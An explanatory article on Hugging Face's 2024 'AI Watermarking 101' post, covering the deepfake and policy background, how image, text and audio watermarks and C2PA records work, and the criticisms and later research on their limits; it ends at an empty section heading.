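# Hugging Face's "AI Watermarking 101" and its posts on marking AI-generated content

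## Before the post: deepfakes, early policy and Hugging Face's first steps (to February 2024)

Hugging Face, the company behind a large public site for sharing AI models, published the blog post *AI Watermarking 101: Tools and Techniques* on 26 February 2024. The post covers ways of marking AI-generated images, text and audio so that a person or program can later tell their origin. It describes the main approaches with their pros and cons, and points readers to tools on the company's site for adding or detecting marks. It is an introduction and reports no controlled tests.

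The byline on Hugging Face credits nine people ("sasha and 8 others"). The A.I. Ethicist's *The Battle Against Deepfakes through AI Watermarking*, a newsletter summary from the following month, lists Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Derek Thomas as the first three. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company, is another. Not all nine were machine-learning researchers. Emily Witko's Hugging Face profile gives her field as diversity, equity and inclusion, and Josef Fukano's gives his as security.

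Users share models, datasets and small apps on the Hub, Hugging Face's public site. In a March 2025 filing to the US government, Hugging Face (2025) described the platform as the most widely used for sharing and collaborating on machine-learning systems. The apps, called Spaces, run in the browser and are often demos of models, so visitors can try a watermarking tool without installing anything.

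Many models on the Hub are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. This makes watermarking awkward for Hugging Face. OpenAI ran its image generator on its own servers and could watermark every picture before the user saw it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on a private machine, where neither the developer nor Hugging Face sees the output.

### Watermarks, metadata and deepfakes

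A watermark is a pattern placed in the content itself that carries information about its origin. It can be visible, like the five coloured squares in the corner of pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 2, or hidden, like pixel changes too small to see but detectable by software. Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file, showing where the file came from and how it was edited. The best-known format for such records is C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. C2PA records, which users see as Content Credentials, carry a digital signature that lets software check them for tampering.

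Suppose someone makes a picture of a kitchen with an AI model, and the file carries both a hidden watermark and a C2PA record. If a friend posts a screenshot of the picture, the record is lost because the screenshot is a new file. Losing it this way takes no skill or bad intent. The watermark may well survive because it is in the pixels, which the screenshot copies.

A detector is software that checks whether AI made a piece of content. Some detectors look for one particular watermark. Others estimate whether AI made unmarked content, which is harder. Either kind can produce a false positive, where it reports human work as AI-made.

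People used "watermarking" loosely at the time. Léautier (2023), in *Digital watermark*, an article from the research lab of the French data-protection regulator, called it an ambiguous notion in AI that can refer to several practices. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguished marking AI output from marking a model to catch people who steal it and from marking training data to catch people who use it without permission. Hugging Face's *AI Watermarking 101* has a broader scope and also covers tools that alter a person's photos so that AI models cannot use them.

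The post's opening sentence uses "deepfake" more loosely still, treating deepfakes and AI-generated content as the same thing. A deepfake is usually understood as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that falsely appears to show a real person or event. *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, adds that its maker intends to misrepresent. The distinction matters because a watermark can at best show that a model made something. The mark would appear on a harmless AI-drawn birthday card but not on a real photograph with a false caption that might deceive a great many people.

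### Swift, Hanks and Biden

The post opens with three cases then in the news. In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The platform temporarily blocked searches containing her name, as The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2024) noted in an editorial calling for laws against such images. A few months earlier, the actor Tom Hanks had warned his followers about a video in which an AI version of him promoted a dental plan. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to stay home.

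"AI Watermarking 101" lists four harms from cases like these: deepfakes sell products, manipulate images of people without their consent, support phishing (tricking people into handing over private information) and mislead voters. The list fits Ofcom's later typology of deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform, with selling products and phishing both counted as fraud. The end of the post adds another harm, that people are accused of faking real material. Srinivasan discusses this problem, commonly called the "liar's dividend", and doubts that detection tools do much about it in practice.

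"AI Watermarking 101" presents the need to identify AI content "quickly and systematically" as urgent because social media spreads deepfakes quickly and widely, and much of the damage comes before anyone can publish a correction. This reasoning fits the Swift images well, since a platform could in principle scan each upload for a mark. But it fits the Biden call badly, because a person answering the phone has no screen for a label to appear on, and no platform stands between the caller and the listener to run a detector.

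### Policy in 2023 and early 2024

In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including one to develop "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarks, to let users know when content is AI-generated. In August, Google DeepMind released a test version of SynthID, a hidden watermark for images.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Department of Commerce to identify and develop standards for labelling AI-generated content. Much of the work fell to the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which first called for public comment. American Action Forum's *Federal AI Action* notes that the call included questions on the economic and security implications of provenance records and watermarking. NIST then had to write a report on ways of authenticating,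 labelling and detecting synthetic content, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments in Response to NIST AI 100-4*. The order did not oblige private companies to watermark anything, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Congress was taking small steps in the same direction. The defence authorisation act for 2024 set up a prize competition for detecting and watermarking AI output, and required the Department of Defense to study and try out provenance metadata on the official audio and video it releases to the public. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a bill that would have gone much further by requiring every AI model to watermark its outputs.

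In Europe the AI Act was close to adoption, and the European Parliament voted for it in March 2024, a few weeks after the post. Srinivasan summarised its relevant provisions as duties to disclose and label AI-generated content in certain contexts and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. (The marking duty that companies now face grew out of this law.)

"AI Watermarking 101" mentions none of this and names no law, bill or executive order, so the only evidence linking it to policy is its timing and what its authors and their colleagues said elsewhere. Mitchell pointed to the White House commitments when VentureBeat asked her about watermarking in late 2023, and on its ethics page Hugging Face recommends its watermarking tools with elections in mind. The authors seem to have known the policy debate and written for readers who were following it, but nothing shows that they wrote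 the post in response to a particular rule.

### What Hugging Face had already done

Hugging Face had begun practical work on marking by October 2023, with Truepic, which sells tools for proving where digital content comes from, and Steg.AI, which sells hidden watermarks. On 5 October Truepic (2023) announced two Spaces on the Hub. "Gen AI with Content Credentials" let a visitor generate a picture with one of several image models, attached a C2PA record to it and displayed the record in an overlay. "Watermarked Content Credentials" combined the same kind of record with Steg.AI's hidden watermark, and Truepic called it the first public showcase of the two methods together.

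Combining metadata with a watermark helps because metadata can hold a detailed, signed history but is easily lost, for example in a screenshot. A watermark holds little information but tends to survive compression and editing. Truepic claimed that the combination gave "significantly more robust" protection than would otherwise be possible, but its announcement contains no measurements.

Jernite, who led the company's work on machine learning and society, welcomed the Spaces as a way to help users manage and annotate a new type of media. Steg.AI's chief executive, Eric Wengrowski, called attempts to recognise AI imagery "a losing strategy". His firm sells an alternative, which works only if whoever generates the image agrees to mark it. Wengrowski also admitted that the partners had little precedent to follow and would use the demo to inform later designs.

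In February 2024 Hugging Face announced a collection on the Hub called *Provenance, Watermarking & Deepfake Detection*, which covers detection as well as marking. It is a curated list of 14 papers and tools, including a 2023 research paper on watermarks for language models. Hugging Face's one-line description offers tools "for more control over non-consensual synthetic content", the problem in the Swift case. On its ethics page, the company recommends the same list and mentions malicious use in elections, as in the Biden case. These problems need different responses. A voter needs to learn that a recording is fake, but a woman in a sexual deepfake usually knows that already and wants the picture removed, so a label saying that AI made it does little for her.

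In a 2024 article for Teen Vogue, a group of Hugging Face executives called nonconsensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" that had to end for good. A year later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quoted those words against the company.

### The sceptics and Mitchell's answer

Researchers had been publicly attacking watermarks for months before the post appeared. Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Wired in 2023 that no reliable watermark existed and that "we broke all of them". His group had removed marks from AI images and, more worryingly for anyone relying on a detector, added marks to human-made ones.

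Srinivasan's guide, published seven weeks before the Hugging Face post, was more measured. He rated watermarks as more accurate and harder to erase or forge than other ways of spotting AI content, but he also listed obstacles to using them, including errors. He wrote that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for uses such as spam filtering or education. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag 100 of every 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

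Another obstacle is that each developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. A newsroom with a suspicious picture would have to try every available detector, and even if all of them came back negative, the picture could still have come from a model whose detector it had not tried. Open release makes this worse, because the developer loses control of the model once people download it. Srinivasan concluded that a realistic aim was to make evasion hard enough that most AI content stays identifiable. Watermarking would help identify the output of popular models but be "of limited use in high-stakes settings".

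Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, two researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote the Council on Foreign Relations essay *Beyond Watermarks* with that year's elections in mind. The essay describes three gaps in watermarking. People who adapt a model can usually remove its watermark, and for Stable Diffusion, then perhaps the most popular image model, this took changing one line of code. Bad actors can forge marks. Some open models will never carry marks, whatever the law in one country requires.

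Their most interesting argument is that wide adoption of watermarking would make the remaining deceptions more convincing. If most AI content carries a mark, people will start to read a missing mark as a sign that something is real, which helps anyone who uses an unmarked model. They will also read a mark as a sign of fakery, so a propagandist can discredit a photograph of a real event by editing it slightly and adding one. The argument is plausible but depends on how audiences will behave, and the essay offers no data on that. The essay still calls watermarking worth pursuing because it adds friction for the average user, but favors laws aimed at the harms themselves, such as nonconsensual intimate images.

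Mitchell had answered this kind of criticism before either piece came out. She told VentureBeat that watermarks may not stop bad actors but are a "really big deal" for good ones, who want something like a nutrition label embedded in AI content. A record of where a work came from and how it changed helps to trace whose consent is needed and who is owed credit or payment, and shows what a model was trained on. She argued that only some users are bad actors, that fewer still have the skill to tamper with a watermark, and that watermarking would be the right tool for the vast majority.

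This is a good argument for the purpose Mitchell had in mind. A magazine that wants its readers to know that an illustration came from a model has no reason to remove the mark, and it gains nothing from a mark that could withstand an expert attack. The argument is much weaker as a reply about deepfakes, because one person can do a lot of harm. A single political consultant commissioned the Biden call, which reached thousands of voters. A deceiver also doesn't need the skill to tamper with a watermark, since models that never add one are free to download, many of them from the Hub. Srinivasan, Klyman and DiResta could have accepted nearly everything Mitchell said about honest users. They objected to promoting watermarks as a defence against people like the consultant, and the Hugging Face post opens with his recording.

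## The February 2024 post: how it explains marking images, text and audio

"AI Watermarking 101" sorts watermarks by when they are added to the content. Some are added by the AI model as it generates. This requires access to the model, but Hugging Face thinks it can make the mark more robust because the model adds it automatically. Other tools mark a finished file, which also works for the output of closed models that only their owners can run. Hugging Face warns that marking afterwards may not suit every type of content, such as text. Software can change a pixel's colour too slightly for anyone to notice, but it can't change a finished sentence that subtly.

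The generating model produces both the text watermark in the post and the image watermark from IMATAG, a watermarking company. Truepic's Spaces and AudioSeal, a speech watermark, work on finished files.

### Tools that protect a person's own images

The post also covers four tools that people can apply to their own pictures before sharing them. Glaze and PhotoGuard make slight changes that a person won't notice but that cause AI models to process the image badly. Nightshade and Fawkes are meant to "poison" training data, so that a system trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong things.

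None of these tools labels AI output, so a deepfake made from an unprotected photo contains nothing to help a viewer or platform recognise it. Potential victims also have to treat each picture themselves before posting it, and they can't protect pictures that are already online.

The post first presents these tools as "related techniques", separate from watermarking, but later puts Nightshade, Fawkes and PhotoGuard under the heading "Watermarking Images". It also describes Fawkes first as a tool that makes fake images of people harder to generate, and then as one that thwarts facial recognition. These are different aims, since software that can't recognise a face may still be able to generate one. Grouping these tools with watermarks matters little in the image section, but it leads to a mistake in the audio section.

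### IMATAG: a mark from the model

In November 2023, Stability AI released SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator. Two days later, IMATAG opened a Space that produced watermarked pictures with it, and IMATAG (2024) explained the method on Hugging Face's community blog in January.

Image generators of this kind first compose a picture in compressed form, and a component called the decoder then turns it into pixels. IMATAG modified only the decoder, adapting a technique from Meta and the French research institute Inria. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes this technique, which trains a decoder further until every image it produces carries a hidden signature.

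IMATAG's version of this training balances how plausible the picture looks against how strongly a fixed detector responds to it. A single setting controls how much weight the detector's response gets. Turning it up makes the mark easier to detect after editing but also easier to see. IMATAG published four decoders, from "weak" to "extreme".

The detector converts an image into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and measures how closely that arrow lines up with one derived from a secret key. IMATAG uses this measurement to calculate a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would line up at least as well by chance. The calculation assumes that arrows from unmarked images are equally likely to point in any direction. IMATAG tested this assumption on 5,000 AI-generated images and found it badly wrong, which would have made the stated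 false positive rates unreliable. After the company corrected the output using a large set of Flickr photos, the same test no longer showed a problem.

IMATAG's benchmarks are also relevant to the idea that marks made during generation are more robust. On about 5,000 SDXL Turbo images, the most reliable mark was IMATAG's own watermark, which is added after generation. It was detected in every unedited image, and it beat the other marks by a wide margin after IMATAG brightened the images, cropped them by half and compressed them. IMATAG sells this watermark, but it also built the decoder versions. The watermark that Stable Diffusion's original code adds by default did worse than random guessing after the same edits.

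Stable Diffusion's default mark is added in a separate step that a user can switch off. IMATAG's decoder has the advantage of having no such step, so a user who wants to remove the mark at the source has to replace the decoder. That is also easy, because Stability AI had published the original, unmarked decoder. The post's claim is therefore right if "robust" means hard to skip and the model's unmarked version stays private, but IMATAG's tests don't support it if "robust" means likely to survive editing.

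### Truepic: a signed record and a watermark

The post credits Truepic with an invisible watermark, but that was Steg.AI's part of the demo. Truepic's was the signed C2PA record.

A C2PA record has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, for example that an AI model created it. The claim connects those statements to whoever signs them, and a digital signature seals the whole record. One required assertion, the "hard binding", normally contains a hash of the content. A hash is a short number computed from a file's data, and changing even one pixel produces a different number.

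The signing software seals the record with a private key. Anyone can check the seal with the matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one. Suppose a forger wants to alter a signed picture and keep its record:

- If the forger changes only the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the record.
- If the forger also puts the new hash into the record, the signature no longer matches the record.
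- If the forger signs the altered record with a different key, the signature is valid, but it comes from a signer that is not on C2PA's list of trusted ones.

The signature therefore exposes tampering but can't prevent it, and it doesn't guarantee that the content is true. C2PA states that a valid record establishes where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since signing, but that viewers still have to decide whether to believe the signer.

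It is easier for a forger to delete the record. Checking software won't flag the file for lacking one, because most files on the internet have no record. Honest users' files lose records too. LinkedIn and TikTok have adopted Content Credentials, but according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*, images still commonly lose the metadata as they circulate online.

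A watermark that survives can point to a stored copy of the lost record, a link that C2PA calls a "soft binding". Truepic's *Open source attribution* describes how the demo used the watermark in a picture that had lost its credentials to retrieve the signed version. *Content Credentials*, guidance that the US National Security Agency and partner agencies issued in January 2025, describes combining credentials and watermarks with a fingerprint. Software computes the fingerprint from the picture itself and looks it up in a database, so nothing has to be added to the image. Both kinds of lookup depend on somebody keeping the stored records available.

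### Text: the green list

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Software then converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token. The text watermark in the post changes the logits.

The method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step, the software does the following:

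1. It computes a hash of the preceding token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is g, often one half.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, d, to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the new logits into probabilities and draws the next token.

The split looks random to a reader but is reproducible, because the same preceding token always gives the same lists. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a later version that can use several preceding tokens. In both versions, a detector that has the hashing rule and the secret key, if there is one, can rebuild the lists from the text without the language model.

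Suppose two tokens are equally likely, one green and the other red, and d = 2. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the bonus multiplies the green token's weight by e², or about 7.4. Its probability rises from 50% to 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), about 88%. Now suppose "Obama" is red and the model gives it a 99% probability after "Barack". If a green token holds the other 1%, the same bonus lowers the probability of "Obama" only to about 93%. The watermark therefore mostly affects the output where several tokens are plausible. The post also mentions a "hard" version that bans red tokens altogether, which would make "Obama" impossible whenever it was red.

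To check a text of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones, G, and computes

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The numerator is how many more green tokens there are than expected by chance. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the surplus measured in those units.

If g = 0.5 and 65% of a text's tokens are green, a 200-token text has 130 green tokens where chance predicts 100, so z = 30 / √50, or about 4.2. Someone who knew nothing of the lists would reach that score about once in 90,000 texts. A 20-token text has 13 green tokens where chance predicts 10, so z = 3 / √5, or about 1.3. Roughly 9% of human texts of that length would score as high, so accusing anyone on this basis would be reckless. The z-test assumes a bell curve and suits large samples, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes, and an exact count for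 20 tokens gives 13% instead of 9%.

A green share of 65% is realistic. *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking* (2025) presents samples of 120 to 150 tokens from a related method. The marked samples were 60 to 66% green, and the unmarked ones 43 to 52%. By the formula above, only one of the three marked samples would reach a score of 4, the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues use in their examples.

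The post gets the dependence on length right but misdescribes the score. It describes detection as calculating the probability that the text comes from the model in question, but the test gives the probability that a text written without the lists would contain so many green tokens. To calculate the probability that a particular essay is AI-written, a teacher would also need to know how many of the essays came from a watermarked model.

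Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on news-like text with OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta. With g = 0.5 and d = 2, the 200-token outputs contained 159.5 green tokens on average, about 80%. A threshold of 4 caught 98.4% of the outputs. Halving the bonus to d = 1 cut this to 77%, because a smaller bonus changes the model's choices less and leaves a weaker mark. None of the roughly 500 human texts crossed the threshold, which is encouraging, but confirming the theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 would take far more human texts.

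Most of the misses were predictable texts. In one, the model reproduced a sports report from its training data almost word for word, so the bonus had little effect and the output scored −1.1. Computer code can have the same problem. The post warns about short texts but not predictable ones, a significant gap given how much code language models write.

Repetition can cause the opposite error. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats "Barack Obama" forty times contains forty green tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this by counting each repeated pair only once.

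Light editing does not remove the mark from a long text. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, and an editor who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can turn two tokens red, the new one and the one after it, whose list depends on it. That leaves at least 600 green tokens and a z-score of about 6.3.

For everyday use, "AI Watermarking 101" recommends Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's toolkit for running language models on servers, which implemented the same algorithm. Any company using the toolkit could therefore watermark its text, but it had to choose to do so.

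### Audio: AudioSeal

AudioSeal adds its mark to finished speech. It uses two neural networks, a generator and a detector, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues trained together in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024). The generator takes a recording and outputs a faint signal of the same length, which software adds to the recording. The detector estimates how likely it is that the mark is present in each sample, a single measurement of the sound wave. AudioSeal uses 16,000 samples a second.

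During training, the software removes the mark from random stretches of a clip by restoring the original sound, inserting silence or splicing in another recording. It also damages the clip with noise, echo, filters or a change of speed. The detector then predicts which samples still carry the mark, and the software adjusts both networks based on the detector's errors. Over time, the generator gets better at making marks that survive the damage, and the detector gets better at finding where they start and stop.

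Another penalty keeps the mark quiet. It relies on auditory masking, in which a louder sound keeps people from hearing a fainter one at the same moment and pitch. The mark therefore gets louder and quieter along with the voice.

The sample-by-sample output is useful against a forger who inserts a few cloned words into a genuine speech. When San Roman and colleagues marked one second of a ten-second clip, the stretch that AudioSeal's detector reported overlapped with the true one by 99%, against 35% for WavMark, an earlier audio watermark. AudioSeal's detector was also 485 times faster than WavMark's on audio with no mark, which would be most of what a social media platform scans.

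AudioSeal averaged 96% accuracy over a range of common edits, and WavMark averaged 85%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best detection threshold for each type of edit. A platform couldn't do that, since it wouldn't know how a recording had been edited before it was uploaded.

### Two mistakes in the audio passage

"AI Watermarking 101" says that audio watermarking usually happens at frequencies people can't hear, below about 20 Hz or above about 20,000 Hz. This doesn't fit AudioSeal, the only actual audio watermark it describes. A digital recording can carry frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. AudioSeal uses 16,000 samples a second, so its limit is 8,000 Hz, well within human hearing.

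San Roman and colleagues also filtered the audio to find which frequencies carry the mark. Detection was still 99% accurate after they removed high frequencies, but fell to 61% after they removed low ones. They conclude that the mark lies in neither the low nor the high frequencies, though the drop to 61% suggests that it depends heavily on the lower ones. The mark is inaudible because the speech masks it.

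A practical reason to put the mark there is that an ordinary phone line carries little above about 3,400 Hz. The line would have removed a 20,000 Hz mark from the fake Biden recording before it reached voters.

The post also lists WaveFuzz and VenoMave as approaches to audio watermarking, though both are data-poisoning methods. *WaveFuzz* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2022) alters voice recordings so that they sound nearly normal but yield misleading features when used to train a model. When a tenth of the data used to update existing models was poisoned, their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. WaveFuzz is thus similar to Nightshade, but for voices, and belongs with the protective tools.

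The post points to *VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020), which describes an attack on speech recognition systems, not a way to label AI speech or protect people. The attacker plants altered recordings in a system's training data so that it mishears one chosen recording, for example taking "eight" for "nine". Altering an average of 0.17% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed 87% of the time.

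### Which of the demos still run

By June 2026 IMATAG's image Space had stopped working, and IMATAG's page on the Hub showed a "Runtime error" for it. The four modified decoders were still available to download, so a programmer could still make marked images with them.

Truepic's *watermarked-content-credentials*, the Space with Steg.AI's watermark, was "Sleeping" in January 2025, and Hugging Face has shown the same status for Truepic's other Space. The text demo, tomg-group-umd's *lm-watermarking*, had the same status around the end of 2024. All three may still work, because the Hub suspends Spaces that nobody visits and can restart them when someone does. However, the text demo no longer matches the post's description. The post lists OPT and Flan-T5 as models to try, but three weeks after it appeared, tomg-group-umd limited the choice to Llama 2.

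One working alternative is an interactive demo of text watermark detection by Pierre Fernandez, who helped develop both Stable Signature and AudioSeal. He published it after the post, and it was running on Hugging Face in April 2026.

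## The limits the authors conceded, and what later posts and tests added (2024 to 2025)

"AI Watermarking 101" (2024) ends with the concession that watermarking "is not foolproof". The post gives several reasons earlier, and the most important concern who can see the code and who can use the detector.

### Open code and public detectors

Publishing watermarking tools lets other developers study and improve them, but it also helps people who want to remove the mark. Hugging Face concedes that a user can drop the marking step if the code that calls it is open. Even if that step is closed, an attacker who knows how the watermark works can look for edits that it doesn't survive, and can use a public detector to check whether an edit has worked.

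As a compromise, Hugging Face proposes opening some parts of a watermarking system and closing others. Truepic keeps its watermarking code closed but publishes a library that anyone can use to verify Content Credentials. IMATAG opened the code that calls its watermarker during generation but kept the watermarker and detector private.

Truepic can safely let everyone check its records, since checking a signature doesn't help anyone forge one. But its library reads signed metadata, so it isn't evidence that a company could safely publish a detector for a hidden watermark. IMATAG's detector is a closer example. Its code was private, but visitors to its Space could submit a picture and get an answer, and an attacker can learn something from each answer.

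In the conference talk *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance*, Fernandez (2026) said a watermark is "extremely easy to attack" for someone who knows everything about the detector, and hard but not impossible to attack for someone who knows nothing about it. He left open whether a safe open-source detector can exist.

This makes it harder to fix another limit conceded in the post, that the IMATAG and Truepic detectors recognise only their own companies' marks. Companies could solve that by sharing their detectors, but the more widely they share them, the easier the marks are to defeat.

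Hugging Face also mentions a Space that tries to spot deepfakes without relying on a watermark. In the company's experience, such tools gave uneven results depending on the quality of the image and the model that made it.

### Text detectors that accuse human writers

For text, "AI Watermarking 101" concedes that short passages give weak evidence and that detectors can wrongly label a lot of human writing as synthetic. Its example is OpenAI's detector, which teachers used to judge whether students had written their assignments with ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew it in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

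OpenAI's detector looked for signs of AI writing in unmarked text, so its failure is little evidence of how well watermarks work. Whoever runs a watermark detector can set its threshold for a chosen false positive rate, as long as the statistical assumptions hold, but detectors for unmarked text offer no such guarantee. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, note that detectors for unmarked text do badly on kinds of text they weren't trained on and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. These detectors also depend on differences between human and machine writing, which may shrink as models improve.

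The post goes too far in the other direction when it says it is "currently impossible" to detect a language model's text without access to the model. GLTR, which the post describes just before this, compares a text with the predictions of various models. It is consistent with the claim, since Hugging Face presents it as working for models that the user can access. OpenAI's detector is not, because it classified text without information about which model might have written it. It performed badly, so detection without the model was unreliable rather than impossible. For watermarked text the claim is wrong, because the green-list detector works without the model.

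### SynthID Text: a tournament between words

On 23 October 2024, Hugging Face and Google DeepMind launched SynthID Text in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running AI models. Dathathri and colleagues published the method in Nature the same day. Google had already announced SynthID Text for its Gemini chatbot in May.

SynthID Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. Suppose a model has written "My favourite fruit is the" and the tournament has four candidates and two rounds:

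1. The software combines the preceding four tokens with secret keys to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Say "mango" gets 0 in round one and 1 in round two, "apple" gets 1 and then 0, and "pear" gets 0 in both.
2. It draws four candidates using the model's own probabilities. The same token can come up twice, and here the draw is mango, apple, mango and pear.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. Apple beats the first mango by 1 to 0. The second mango ties with pear at 0, and a random choice sends mango through.
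4. In round two, mango beats apple by 1 to 0 and becomes the next token.

A detector with the keys can recompute the scores from the finished text and average them. About half the scores are 1 in text written without the keys, but the share is higher in watermarked text because tokens with a score of 1 tend to win.

How much higher depends on how much choice the model had. If two different tokens meet in round one, the winner has a score of 1 unless both have 0, so the probability is 3/4. If a token meets a copy of itself, the probability stays at 1/2. Let c be the probability that two draws produce the same token. The winner then has a score of 1 with probability

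1/2 + (1 − c)/4

If the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, c is 0.5 and the result is 62.5%. If it gives "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack", c is about 0.98 and the result is 50.5%, which leaves almost no watermark to detect.

The tournament's advantage over the green list is that, averaged over all possible random scores, each token wins exactly as often as the model would have picked it. When one token dominates, the green list's bonus makes the alternatives more common on average than they would be without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a tournament with more than two competitors per match, which leaves a stronger mark but no longer preserves the model's probabilities on average.

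### Settings and weaknesses

In Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), developers get three main numbers to work with:

- **20 to 30 secret keys.** Each key adds a round. More rounds give more evidence per token, but each one uses up some of the model's freedom to choose, so later rounds add less. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. Drawing candidates for 30 rounds would take more than a billion of them, so practical software calculates the tournament's effect on the probabilities instead.
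- **A context length of 5.** This counts the new token and the four before it. A longer context makes the mark easier to detect but more fragile. At a length of 5, changing one token can spoil the scores of that token and the next four, whereas with the basic green list it affects only two tokens.
- **At least 10,000 examples to train a detector.** These include both marked and unmarked text. Every configuration needs its own detector, although models that split text into tokens in the same way can share one.

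Hugging Face tells developers to keep the configuration private, since others could use it to copy the watermark. This is a neater compromise than IMATAG's or Truepic's, because the whole algorithm can be public and only a short list of numbers has to stay secret. It doesn't stop people from skipping the marking step, though, since the watermark is an optional setting that anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave off. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult.

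The mark survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. The mark is also weaker on factual answers, for the reason the "Obama" example shows. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) gives the examples of asking for the capital of France or a Wordsworth poem, where changing the words would make the answer wrong.

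This weakness could grow because, as Dathathri and colleagues note, larger and more advanced models tend to spread probability over fewer possible next tokens, which leaves less room for a watermark.

### The Gemini experiment

Google tested whether users would notice the watermark by sending a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher for the watermarked model and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

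The rates are shares of the ratings users gave, so unrated responses don't count and the effective sample is smaller than 20 million. Even so, the rates are good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm ordinary chatbot answers. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark also added only 0.57% to the time per token on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open-weight models, raising it from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

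Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on Gemma and Mistral models, not in the Gemini experiment. They found that SynthID Text was easier to detect than the best comparable methods at the same text length or the same loss of quality.

OpenAI also had a text watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed with the company. According to *Highlights from the First ICLR 2025 Watermarking Workshop* (2025), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, he said that OpenAI had not deployed it because of concerns about output quality, public detectability and deliberate removal. Google's experiment is good evidence against the concern about quality, but it has no bearing on removal. Hugging Face says that SynthID Text isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries.

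### Marks inside the model

The 2024 post distinguished marks that a model adds during generation from marks that other software adds later. *A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2025) further divides the methods used during generation into "out-of-model" methods, which change how the software generates content but leave the model unchanged, and "in-model" methods, which change the model's parameters.

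The green list and SynthID Text are out-of-model, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets an unmarked model and can choose whether to mark its output. Stable Signature, the technique that IMATAG adapted, is in-model, so the downloaded model already produces marked images. Fernandez says in his thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, that a developer can release such a model openly without revealing the watermark. However, the developer has to train the mark into the model. Rebuffi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, also call in-model marks the better option for open releases.

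All this assumes that the mark stays in the model, but people routinely modify the models they download. They train them further for a particular task (fine-tuning), store the parameters less precisely to save memory (quantization) or combine several models into one (merging). Gloaguen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested existing in-model watermarks for language models and concluded that they were not durable. In their tests, quantization did little damage, but even a small amount of fine-tuning could remove the mark. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject such as mathematics sometimes did less damage than training on general text.

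This is a serious problem because fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to download an open-weight model, and a user can destroy the watermark without knowing that it exists. Merging can also destroy a watermark, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), which introduces the first watermark designed specifically to survive it. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes another watermark for open language models. It stayed detectable after quantization, but so did the older methods in the same test.

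Most companies have chosen to watermark images after generating them, for practical reasons that Fernandez gave in his 2026 talk. Tree-Ring, a watermark that changes the random noise an image generator starts from, takes about ten seconds to detect in each picture, which is far too slow for Facebook or Instagram. A new image model would double the work because the detector would have to check for both versions. A mark added afterwards doesn't depend on the model, and the same tool can mark real photographs from a company's cameras. Fernandez still considers marks made during generation more secure against deliberate removal.

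### How well the marks hold up

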